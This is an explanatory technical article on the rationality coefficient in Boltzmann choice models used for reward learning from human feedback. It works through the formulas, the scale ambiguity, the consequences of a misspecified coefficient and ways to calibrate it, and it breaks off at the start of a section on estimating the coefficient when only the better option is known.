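# Estimating the rationality coefficient and rater confidence in Boltzmann choice models

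## What is the rationality coefficient, and what does it measure?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses people's choices to infer what they want. Writing a goal down by hand is hard for most real tasks, so the designer collects feedback instead. For example, a person might pick the better of two chatbot answers or guide a robot arm through a task. The system then looks for a reward function that explains this feedback. A reward function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number.

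People make careless mistakes, get bored and misjudge close calls, so the system also needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. The standard one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the person choosing (the rater) picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always. A single number, the rationality coefficient β, sets how often the rater picks the better option. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. Psychologists and economists used models of this form long before machine learning researchers did. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) calls the Boltzmann model the dominant one for the safety tuning of large language models.

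### The formula

Suppose a rater chooses from a set of options, and each option c has a reward r(c). The Boltzmann choice model gives each option a weight of exp(β × r(c)), where exp(x) means the constant 2.718... raised to the power x. The chance of choosing an option is its share of the total weight:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′)

If three options have rewards 0, 1 and 2, their weights at β = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the rater picks the worst option 9% of the time, the middle one 24% and the best one 67%. At β = 2, the rater picks the best option 87% of the time.

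With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's weight leaves a simpler expression, in which the reward gap is r(A) − r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

Statisticians call the model with β = 1 the Bradley–Terry model, after Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. The table gives the chance that the rater picks the better option, for three sizes of gap.

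| β | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A rater's error rate depends on both β and how close the options are in value. A rater with β = 2 is almost always right on easy questions but not much better than chance on hard ones. Freedman and colleagues concede that the model misses many nuances of human decisions, but they think it probably succeeds because it predicts more mistakes when the options are close.

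How often a rater chooses the best option also depends on the number of options. With one option of reward 1 and one of reward 0, a rater with β = 2 chooses the better one 88% of the time. With 99 options of reward 0, the same rater chooses the best option only 7% of the time, because the 99 small weights add up. A rater would need a β of about 6.6 to choose it 88% of the time from the larger set.

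Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the model's exponential form from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If one knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average amount ε, many probability distributions are possible. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out of these, because it adds no further assumptions. When the constraint is on the average, that is the Boltzmann distribution. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the shortfall equals the probability of a mistake, so ε = 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and ε = 0.12 to β = 2. A shortfall above 0.5 is worse than guessing and corresponds to a negative β, which means the rater tends to pick the worse option.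 The derivation justifies the formula for someone who knows only the average shortfall, but it is not evidence that real people's mistakes follow the curve.

Some papers write the rationality coefficient β as α, and others use its inverse, the temperature τ = 1/β, so a high temperature means erratic choices. In language-model training, β can also denote a different quantity, the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point.

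### The same formula for demonstrations and stop commands

A comparison is clearly a choice, and Jeon and colleagues noticed that many other kinds of feedback are too, if we consider what else the person could have done. They describe each kind of feedback using a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set contains the options that were open to the person, whether or not anybody listed them. The grounding function maps each option to a trajectory, meaning a complete course of behaviour by the robot. This mapping is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories, and an option such as pressing a button is not a trajectory.

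In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories shown to the person, and the grounding maps each trajectory to itself. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the choice set is every trajectory they could have performed. The formula is the same, except that the sum in the denominator runs over all of those trajectories.

A person who can press a robot's off switch chooses between pressing it and doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues interpret pressing it as choosing the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing as choosing the path the robot was about to complete. Suppose finishing the path has a reward 3 lower than standing still, because there is a vase in the way. At β = 1, the person presses the switch 95% of the time. The robot can then take the press as evidence that its plan was worse than stopping. They treat physical corrections,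 spoken instructions and even the state in which people have left a room the same way. If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and not on the other pieces, the learner can multiply the probabilities together, with a separate β for each feedback type.

But the choice set is the designer's guess, and designers guess differently. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) model a stop command as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot, rather than between stopping and doing nothing. They also treat a demonstration as a chain of separate choices, one per action, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance in a world with chance events. Both versions are sensible, but as in the 99-option example above, the same behaviour calls for a different β when the list of alternatives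 is longer. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit choice set is risky because the designer never observes it and may get it wrong.

### From choices back to a reward

The formula gives the probability of each choice from the rewards, but the learner has to infer the rewards from the choices. One way to do this is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a list of candidate reward functions, called the hypothesis space, and assigns each a probability. After every choice, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

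Suppose a learner is comparing two candidates. Under the first, A is better than B by 1, and under the second, B is better than A by 1. The learner starts with a 50% probability on each, and the rater picks A. If the learner assumes β = 2, this choice had an 88% chance under the first candidate and a 12% chance under the second, so the first candidate's probability rises to 88%. A second vote for A raises it to 98%. If the learner assumes β = 0.5, the probability reaches only 62% after one vote and 73% after two. If it assumes β = 0, the probability stays at 50% whatever the rater picks. As β grows very large, each answer approaches a hard constraint that eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it, including the true one if the rater made a mistake. The coefficient therefore determines how much each answer counts, and a wrong value makes the learner update too much or too little.

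Maximum likelihood is the alternative. Here the learner keeps no list of probabilities and simply picks the one reward function that gives the observed choices the highest probability. Designers turn to it when the reward is a neural network with far too many possible settings to enumerate. For a single pair the calculation fits on one line. If the rater picks A a fraction p of the time, the best-fitting gap is

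reward gap = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rater who picks A 73 times out of 100 gives a gap of about 1 when the learner assumes β = 1.

Mistakes are useful in this calculation because their frequency depends on the distance between the options' scores. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that asks professors which kinds of research paper suit a student. The three kinds have true scores of 8, 5 and 1, and the professors have coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50. The professor with a coefficient of 50 almost always picks the better kind, which reveals the order of the three kinds but almost nothing about the distances between their scores. The professor with a coefficient of 0.01 picks the better kind 50.7% of the time when the gap is 3 and 51.7% when it is 7. With enough answers, the system can use that difference to work out the distances as well,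 but only if it already knows that the coefficient is 0.01.

### Why the scale is missing

Go back to the rater who picked A 73 times out of 100. Assuming β = 2 gives a gap of 0.5, and assuming β = 0.5 gives a gap of 2. All three pairs of numbers predict the same 73%, and a million further answers would not separate them. Since the formula contains only the product of β and the gap, multiplying every reward by some positive number c and dividing β by c leaves every choice probability as it was:

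(β/c) × (c × r(A) − c × r(B)) = β × (r(A) − r(B))

This scale ambiguity arises in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025), which infers the payoffs of a two-player game from how people play. A highly rational player with little at stake looks exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Real data sets have the same ambiguity. Freedman and colleagues point out that several well-known language-model projects assumed a single canonical rater even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If every pair of options had the same gap in value and all raters had the same β, those rates would put the product of β and the gap at roughly 1.9 and 1.1, respectively. The disagreement rate alone can't determine β and the gap separately.

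Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference either, but that is harmless, because only gaps ever matter.

Having several raters who share one reward function helps somewhat, because their coefficients can be compared. If one rater picks the better option 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time on the same pair, the second rater's coefficient is twice the first's, whatever the reward gap between the options. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Relatively Rational* to recover the ratios between raters' coefficients from choices alone. The absolute values can't be determined without adopting a convention, and the literature has several.

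Where the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from people, the designer can require the weights to have unit norm, or length 1, meaning that their squares add up to 1. Jeon and colleagues do this in their simulations, as do Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) for the robot experiments in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Virk and colleagues found that if the assumed length is wrong, the estimated weights still point in the right direction, but the estimated temperature is off by the same factor as the length. For example, if the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, a learner that assumes length 1 estimates a temperature of 0.4, which corresponds to a β of 2.5 instead of the true 0.5.

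One convention is to make the weights sum to one. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses it for weights that cannot be negative. The comparisons must also vary enough to test every feature separately, because no convention can recover a weight that no question tested.

**Centred and normalised rewards.** A learner that scores a fixed list of items, without using features, can shift the scores to average zero and scale them to a root-mean-square of 1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this after every round of fitting and rescales the raters' coefficients to match.

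**One rater as the reference.** In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) divide every coefficient by the largest one in the group, so the most trusted rater always has a coefficient of 1. They prove that the data then determine both rewards and coefficients, up to an additive constant in the rewards and a shared sign, provided that the comparisons link all the trajectories and the raters overlap on enough pairs whose rewards differ. The sign is ambiguous because coefficients may be negative, to allow for raters who reliably choose the worse option, and flipping the sign of every reward and every coefficient at once changes no prediction. To resolve this, the method relies on reliable raters outnumbering hostile ones.

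**A known range.** Freedman and colleagues fix the lowest and highest possible score in advance and stretch the estimates to fit between them.

These conventions can give different values of β for the same person. Suppose a learner has two features and estimates from the data that β times the weight is 3 for the first feature and 4 for the second. Under the unit-norm convention, β is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights must sum to one, β is 7 and the weights are 3/7 and 4/7. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres would also change β.

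β therefore has no absolute meaning, as Bobu and colleagues say of their own estimates, and the published values support this. Shejole and colleagues give a perfect annotator a coefficient of 1, the maximum on their scale. But when the list has only two items, their normalised scores are +1 and −1, so this annotator still picks the worse item 12% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues give a 1 to the best person in the group, who could be an expert or only the least careless of a careless crowd. Freedman and colleagues give an accurate professor a coefficient of 50. Comparing such values across papers is meaningless, but comparing them makes sense within one paper that uses a single convention and choice set.

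Ghosal and colleagues note that much earlier work leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is harmless for a single rater when the reward can take any scale, because rescaling the rewards compensates for any difference in β. But if something else constrains the scale of the rewards, such as a unit-norm rule or a prior that favours rewards of a certain size, β = 1 becomes a factual claim about the rater that can be false.

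A convention for the scale works only while β stays constant across a rater's answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β vary from pair to pair, as it would if people paid more attention to some questions than to others, and adds a default, which is a leaning towards one option unrelated to reward. The paper proves that, with suitable defaults, any reward function fits any set of choice frequencies. Even without defaults, every reward function that orders each compared pair the way the majority of answers does fits perfectly. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model can resolve this ambiguity.

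### Carefulness, or fit

Ghosal and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how good an optimiser the rater is. On this reading, a low value means that the rater knows what they want but often fails to pick it, because the task is hard, the interface is clumsy or they are distracted.

The learner estimates how closely the choices follow the best reward function in its hypothesis space, which may not include the person's actual reward function. For example, a tenant might always prefer the brighter of two flats, while the learner's candidate rewards involve only rent and floor area. If brightness is unrelated to both, the tenant's answers will agree with any rule about rent and area roughly half the time, and the best-fitting β will be close to 0 even though the tenant has made no mistakes. If the learner also has brightness as a feature, the same answers yield the highest β its settings allow.

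Bobu and colleagues build on this second reading. Their robot infers β together with the reward. They call the inferred β situational confidence, which measures how well the robot's candidate rewards explain the input it has just received. A low value across all candidates suggests a problem with the robot's model, and the person may be perfectly careful.

Both readings use the same formula and produce the same number, but they need different remedies. If the tenant is careless, asking more questions helps because random mistakes average out. But if the model leaves out brightness, the learner still won't know why the tenant chose those flats, however many questions they answer.

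## What happens to the learned reward when the coefficient is set wrong?

The learner never observes a rater's true β, so it uses an assumed coefficient, β̂, which may be several times too high or too low. In the earlier Bayesian example, the first candidate reward puts A ahead of B by 1, the second puts B ahead by 1, and each starts at 50%. This time the rater answers the same question ten times and picks A six times.

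Each vote for A multiplies the odds on the first candidate by exp(β̂), and each vote for B divides them by the same factor. Four votes on each side cancel, and the two remaining votes for A leave odds of exp(2β̂) to 1. The learner assigns a 73% probability to A being better if β̂ = 0.5, and 99.995% if β̂ = 5.

If A really is better and the rater's true β is 0.5, the rater picks A 62% of the time and gets four or fewer of ten answers right about 13% of the time. Then a learner that assumes β̂ = 5 is nearly certain of the wrong reward. More generally, a 6–4 split from this rater favors the wrong option 27% of the time. The learner with β̂ = 0.5 estimates this risk correctly, while the learner with β̂ = 5 estimates it at about 1 in 22,000.

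Both learners favour the same candidate, because the two candidates are mirror images and β̂ changes only how strongly the votes count. The false confidence does harm when a decision depends on it. Suppose that acting on the favoured candidate gains 1 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, and that waiting gains and loses nothing. At 73% confidence, acting would lose about 2 on average, so the first learner waits. The second learner, at 99.995%, acts and loses about 2 on average.

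### Too high and too low in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect in simulations, where the experimenter knows the true β. Their world is a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a number, and the four numbers form a vector of length 1. The learner considers 1,000 such vectors. A simulated rater who follows the Boltzmann model exactly gives five pieces of feedback, which are all demonstrations, all comparisons or all stop commands. The learner then averages the 1,000 vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and plans the best route under the average reward.

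They score the route by its normalised regret:

regret = 1 − (reward of the learned route − reward of random movement) / (reward of the best route − reward of random movement)

The true reward function scores all three routes. A regret of 0 means the learner does as well as if it had known the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

The simulations compare three choices of β̂: a default of 1, the true value, and a value fitted beforehand on tasks with a known reward. When the rater was very noisy, the default was too high and led to much more regret than the true value. The fitted value did about as well as the true one. When the rater was more reliable than the default assumed, the default led to about the same regret as the true value. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side.

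Underestimating the coefficient did increase another measure of error, the squared distance between the learned and true reward vectors. The paper attributes this to the fact that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Shrinkage would also increase the distance, because when the posterior is flat, the learner averages vectors that point in many directions and gets a short vector. If the true vector has length 1, an average that points the same way but has length 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49, yet it leads to the same route.

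The comparison is limited because the default β stays at 1 while the true β varies, so the learner overestimates β only for careless raters and underestimates it only for careful ones. A careful rater's five answers contain few mistakes for any learner to misread. These runs therefore don't show how much a learner loses if it assumes a β of 0.1 for a careless rater whose true β is 0.5.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner on every combination of true and assumed β, using four values that ranged from random to optimal behaviour in their gridworlds. They repeated this over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it really was. The pattern changed with more data, but overall a slight underestimate still looked better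 than an overestimate. They compared the probability the learner gives to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gives it, which doesn't measure how much reward the learner would lose. The result supports the same advice with a different algorithm, but suggests keeping the underestimate slight.

### The three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues also offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry. The intuition is sound, but the proofs do not fully establish the propositions.

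The first proposition is false. According to it, a low β̂ does no harm when the rater always picks the best option, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂. The proof keeps the numerator of the choice formula, exp(β̂ × reward of the chosen option), but drops the denominator, which also depends on the reward function. For example, if the true reward gap between A and B is 1 and the rater picks A, that choice has a likelihood of 0.73 under the true reward at β̂ = 1. It has a likelihood of 0.88 under a reward with a gap of 2, so the true reward is not the maximum-likelihood estimate.

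Fixing the length of the reward vector doesn't repair the proof. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and A beats B by one unit on both features. The true gap is again 1. Weights of 0.71 and 0.71 also have length 1, but they give a gap of 1.41 and a likelihood of 0.80. The proposition holds at the extremes. At β̂ = 0, all rewards have the same likelihood, and as β̂ grows without limit, every reward under which the rater's choices are uniquely best approaches a likelihood of 1. Between these extremes, we can conclude only that a perfect rater never gives an answer that contradicts the true reward.

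According to the second proposition, the learner grows more confident (its posterior becomes less spread out) as β̂ rises. The proof covers only β̂ = 0 and the limit as β̂ approaches infinity, and between them confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose A scores higher than the alternative under both candidate rewards, by 0.1 under one and by 3 under the other, and the rater picks A. At β̂ = 0, the learner gives each candidate 50%. At β̂ = 1, it gives the candidate with the larger gap 64%. At β̂ = 100, both are back at 50% because both predict the choice almost perfectly. When the candidates are mirror images, as in the 6–4 example, confidence rises steadily with β̂ whenever the votes are uneven.

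The remaining proposition is that after a rater makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ rises. The proof shows only that this likelihood is at most exp(−β̂ × shortfall), where the shortfall is the reward the rater gave up by choosing badly. The likelihood can rise before it falls. For example, if three options have true rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 and the rater picks the one worth 1.9, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward is 33% at β̂ = 0, 44% at β̂ = 1, 38% at β̂ = 5 and below 1% at β̂ = 50.

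A low likelihood for the true reward matters only if another candidate has a higher one on the same answers. With the mirror-image candidates, each correct answer multiplies the odds on the true reward by exp(β̂), and each mistake divides them by the same factor. A high β̂ therefore does the most harm when mistakes outnumber correct answers. This is most likely with a careless rater and few answers, which is where the damage occurred in the simulations.

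### When the reward scale absorbs the error

Because of the scale ambiguity, a wrong β̂ is harmless if the learner uses maximum likelihood, applies one β̂ to all the feedback and lets the rewards take any size. The rewards simply come out rescaled:

learned reward = (β / β̂) × the reward it would have learned with the true β

A learner that assumes β̂ = 5 when the true β is 0.5 estimates every reward difference at a tenth of the value it would get with the correct β. For any data set, the ranking of the options and the best plan stay the same. The rater's mistakes can still make that ranking wrong, but they affect it in the same way at every positive β̂.

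Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for learning from demonstrations. They assume the learner has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. They prove that if the person follows the Boltzmann model, a learner with the wrong coefficient still ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward does. They also prove that this full ranking is guaranteed only if the rest of the model is correct. If the learner needs only the best behaviour, the person's choices need not follow the exponential curve, as long as the best action in each state is always the most likely one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result about the coefficient at greater length.

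*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in the rationality coefficient but none in the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

### When the error changes the ranking

The learner can offset a wrong coefficient by rescaling the reward only if the reward's scale is free to change. Skalse and Abate find that restricting the set of rewards makes little difference to their results, but their definition of robustness requires some reward in the restricted set to reproduce the observed behaviour. Restricting rewards to weighted sums of features meets this condition because the weights can still grow or shrink, while fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 usually violates it.

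Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, if the length of the weight vector is capped, a wrong coefficient just rescales the learned reward only when β/β̂ times the true length is within the cap. A β̂ that is too low can violate this condition because it requires larger weights. If the length is instead fixed exactly, an error in either direction violates it.

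Suppose the tenant choosing flats has true weights of 0.6 for floor area and 0.8 for brightness, which give a weight vector of length 1. The true β is 0.5. Each question offers two flats that differ by one unit of either floor area or brightness. The tenant picks the larger flat 57% of the time and the brighter one 60% of the time. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood from unlimited answers and must keep the vector's length at 1. The table gives the weights it learns, with floor area first.

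| β̂ | Half the questions about floor area | Nine in ten about floor area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.99 and 0.17 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.09 and 1.00 | 0.06 and 1.00 |

At β̂ = 5, the true weights predict that the tenant picks the larger flat 95% of the time and the brighter one 98% of the time, but the tenant actually picks each far less often. Shrinking both weights would improve the fit, but the length rule forbids it, so the learner shrinks the floor-area weight almost to zero and accepts a bad fit on brightness. It then rejects a flat with two more units of floor area and one unit less of brightness, although the tenant would gain 0.4 in reward from it.

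Underestimation is harmless in the balanced column but not in the other. At β̂ = 0.05, no weights of length 1 can predict a choice more lopsided than about 51% to 49%. The learner improves the fit most by putting its limited weight on what most of the questions ask about, so the weights reflect the designer's choice of questions more than what the tenant wants. More answers wouldn't help in either case.

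A wrong coefficient gives the rater's answers the wrong weight relative to the prior. Suppose earlier evidence gave a 90% probability to B being better, and the rater then splits 6–4 for A. With β̂ = 0.5, the probability that A is better rises from 10% to 23%. With β̂ = 5, it rises to 99.96%, so a margin of two votes outweighs the earlier evidence. If β̂ is too low, the estimate stays too close to the prior. Three straight votes for A from a rater with β = 2 should raise the probability from 10% to 98%, but a learner that assumes 0.2 raises it only to 17%. Unlike the length rule, a prior usually matters less as answers accumulate.

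Using one coefficient for several feedback types can make the learner favour the wrong reward. Suppose a person gives physical corrections with β = 0.2 and answers comparisons with β = 3, and both types of feedback concern the same two candidates, whose rewards differ by 1. Six of ten corrections favour the wrong candidate, and the one comparison favours the right one. With the correct coefficients, the comparison adds 3 to the log odds on the true reward and the two surplus wrong corrections subtract 0.4, so the learner gives the true reward a probability of 93%. If it assumes β̂ = 1 for both types, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability falls to 27%. No other shared positive value fixes this, because two surplus corrections outweigh one comparison whenever all feedback has the same coefficient.

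The rationality coefficient β differs between raters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses a perceptual experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of each person's choice curve, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

The same paper shows how such differences can reverse a ranking when they vary from pair to pair. Items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version of the example, β is 0.4 when people compare A with B, 0.2 for A with C and 2 for B with C. People then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is correct on every pair, but a learner that fits one shared β̂ to equal numbers of answers on each pair ranks B above A.

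When each pair is compared equally often, the fit orders the items by their total wins. If people judge each pair 100 times, A wins 120 of its comparisons and B wins 128, because B wins most of its comparisons with C, so the fit ranks B above A. If every rater judged every pair equally often and each had a single β for all pairs, the fit would preserve the correct order, but the gaps between the items' rewards would still be distorted.

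### When the size of the reward matters

Even if the ranking is unaffected, a later step may use the size of the learned reward. For example, a robot might weigh the benefit of tidying a room against a known energy penalty of 1.5. The true benefit is 1 in the same units, so the robot should not tidy. If β̂ is half the true β, the learned benefit is 2, and the robot tidies. If the penalty were 0.7, the robot should tidy, but a β̂ of twice the true β would shrink the learned benefit to 0.5, and the robot would not tidy. Virk and colleagues warn that this bias in scale also invalidates theoretical guarantees about the recovered rewards.

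The KL penalty in language-model training involves the same trade-off. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, the true reward gap between them is 1, and the penalty has strength 1. Ideal tuning would make the model give the better answer 73% of the time. If the reward model's β̂ is half the true value, the tuned model gives the better answer 88% of the time, and if β̂ is twice the true value, 62%. A designer who adjusts the penalty by trial and error can cancel this error, often without knowing that β̂ caused it.

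Villin and colleagues bound the loss from a wrong coefficient in sequential tasks. They score a plan by its reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, so the best plan depends on the size of the reward relative to the bonus. For modest errors in the coefficient, the loss is at most proportional to (β/β̂ − 1)². Collecting more demonstrations cannot remove this loss, because the rescaled reward fits the data perfectly.

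The bound is larger when β̂ is too low than when it is too high by the same percentage. If β̂ is 20% too low, β/β̂ is 1.25 and the squared term is 0.063. If β̂ is 20% too high, the ratio is 0.83 and the term is 0.028. These are upper limits, not measured losses, but they give no reason to underestimate β when the reward's size matters.

### The price of a low value

A low β̂ keeps the posterior flat, so the learner needs more answers to reach the same confidence. Suppose the rater's true β is 2, and the learner repeatedly queries one pair with a gap of 1 until the posterior probability that one option is better reaches 95%. With β̂ = 2, one option must lead by two votes, which takes about 2.5 answers on average. With β̂ = 0.5, the required lead is six votes, which takes about 8 answers, and with β̂ = 0.1 it is 30 votes, which takes about 39. The extra answers reduce the error rate far below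 what the designer required. With β̂ = 0.5, the chance that the learner stops on the wrong option is about 1 in 160,000, although the designer had accepted 1 in 20.

Overestimating β instead makes the learner stop too early. If the rater's true β is 0.5, a learner with the correct value needs about 22 answers on average. A learner that assumes β is 5 stops after the first answer, when it assigns a 99.3% probability to a conclusion that has a 62% chance of being right.

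The advice to err low therefore makes most sense when answers are few, mistakes do serious harm and the learner can act cautiously while it is unsure. Then a low β̂ mostly slows learning, while a high one can produce a confident error. The advice makes less sense when each answer is expensive to collect, when the designer has asked about some features far more than others, or when a later step trades the reward off against something else. A low value also misleads a learner that picks its own questions, as a later section explains. The advice also sets no lower limit, although a learner with β̂ = 0 never learns anything.

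The learner can also limit the damage from mistakes by assuming that some answers are random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version from Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which the rater follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. No single answer about a pair can then multiply the odds by more than 19, however high β̂ is. This helps most against an occasional slip on an easy question. For the 6–4 split at β̂ = 5, it lowers the learner's confidence only from 99.995% to 99.6%, far above the 73% that a true β of 0.5 would justify.

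## How is the coefficient fitted when the correct answers are known?

Instead of guessing β, a designer can measure it through calibration, which reverses reward learning. The designer gives the person a known reward function, collects feedback on it and picks the β̂ that makes this feedback most probable. For example, the person might read that blue tiles earn 2 points and red tiles lose 1, and then say which of two routes scores better. The designer can calculate both scores and so knows whether each answer is right.

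For a choice c from a set of options, Ghosal and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the choice formula:

β × r(c) − ln(sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′)

With several choices, the designer adds up these terms and searches for the β that maximizes the total. At that β, the average reward of the person's choices equals the average reward the model predicts. The known reward removes the scale ambiguity because the designer has set the size of every reward gap.

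### The estimate for comparisons and its error

If every comparison has the same known gap, the earlier formula for the best-fitting gap can be solved for β instead:

β̂ = ln(right / wrong) / gap

The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak determines the standard error, which measures how far β̂ typically lands from the true value. If the rater is right with probability p, each comparison adds gap² × p × (1 − p) to what statisticians call the Fisher information. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total:

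standard error = 1 / (gap × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

Suppose a rater answers 20 comparisons with a gap of 1 and gets 15 right. Then β̂ = ln(15/5) = 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.52. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.1, which corresponds to accuracies from 52% to 89%. Halving the standard error takes 80 comparisons in total.

Good luck also moves the estimate more than bad luck does. With 17 right answers, β̂ rises by 0.64 to 1.73, while with 13 it falls by 0.48 to 0.62. Since overestimates tend to do more harm when answers are few, a cautious designer could subtract one standard error and use 0.58.

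If the rater gets all 20 right, there is no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as β grows. A perfect score gives only a rough lower limit on β, because raters with β below 1.8 achieve it less than 5% of the time. The designer must therefore set an upper limit or add a prior. A simple prior adds imaginary answers to the count. Adding half a right answer and half a wrong one gives β̂ = 3.7, while adding one of each gives 3.0, and the designer can't tell from the data which is better. A low score can also make β̂ negative for a rater who leans towards the better option. With β = 0.5, this happens about 9% of the time, when the rater gets nine or fewer right.

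### Which pairs measure β best

On a very hard pair, every rater is close to 50%, so the score hardly depends on β. On a very easy pair, almost every rater is right. The best pairs lie in between. Writing x for β × gap, the information from one comparison is x² × p × (1 − p) / β². Setting its derivative to zero gives

x × (2p − 1) = 2

The solution is x ≈ 2.4, where the rater is right about 92% of the time. The table shows how many comparisons the designer needs to reduce the standard error to a quarter of β.

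| β × gap | Rater is right | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 270 |
| 1 | 73% | about 81 |
| 2.4 | 92% | about 36 |
| 4 | 98% | about 57 |
| 6 | 99.8% | about 180 |
| 8 | 99.97% | about 750 |

The best gap depends on β, which the designer doesn't know yet. It is 4.8 for a rater with β = 0.5 and 0.48 for a rater with β = 5. A gap half the ideal size still gives 58% of the information that the ideal gap would, and one twice the ideal size gives 42%, so a designer can start with a spread of gaps and then concentrate on the useful ones.

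A spread of gaps also allows a check on the model. With a single gap, you can always find a β that fits the rater's score perfectly. Suppose, though, that a rater is right 75% of the time both at a gap of 1 and at a gap of 3. The score at a gap of 1 gives a β of 1.10, and the score at a gap of 3 gives a β of 0.37. No single β fits both scores, and the rater may be losing concentration at random.

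### Calibrating on some rewards and testing on another

In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four randomly chosen rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. They report mean fitting errors of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stop commands, but do not state whether these errors are absolute, relative or squared. If 0.06 is an absolute error from 20 comparisons, β was probably small, because 20 comparisons give a standard error of about a third of β even when the differences in reward between the compared options are ideal.

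They also ran a user study with seven people aged 21 to 58, in the same kind of coloured grid. Each person gave 25 demonstrations, five for each of five rewards, and then answered 25 comparisons, again five per reward. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls awkward. The marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see both routes, with a count of the steps on each colour.

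For each of seven people, the researchers held out one of five rewards at a time, fitted β on the other four and used it to learn the held-out reward, which gave 35 trials. For demonstrations, the fitted β led to better results than the default of 1 (p = 0.02). If fitting had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Fitting made little difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The result was strongest when the learner could choose to ask for either a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

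The study shows that the procedure can work on real human input and that the default can suit an awkward interface badly, but seven people are too few to show how much a typical person's feedback would benefit. The p-values overstate the certainty because the statistical test treated the 35 trials as independent. Each person's five trials reflect the same skills, and any two of them share three of their four calibration rewards. The result for comparisons doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Since everyone gave demonstrations first, practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between the two feedback types. The researchers assigned the held-out rewards as well as the calibration ones, so the study can't show whether the fitted β suits people's own rewards.

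### When only the better option is known

Freedman and colleagues need less than a full reward function. They look at how often a rater picks the worse of two items, call this probability P, and estimate

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1)

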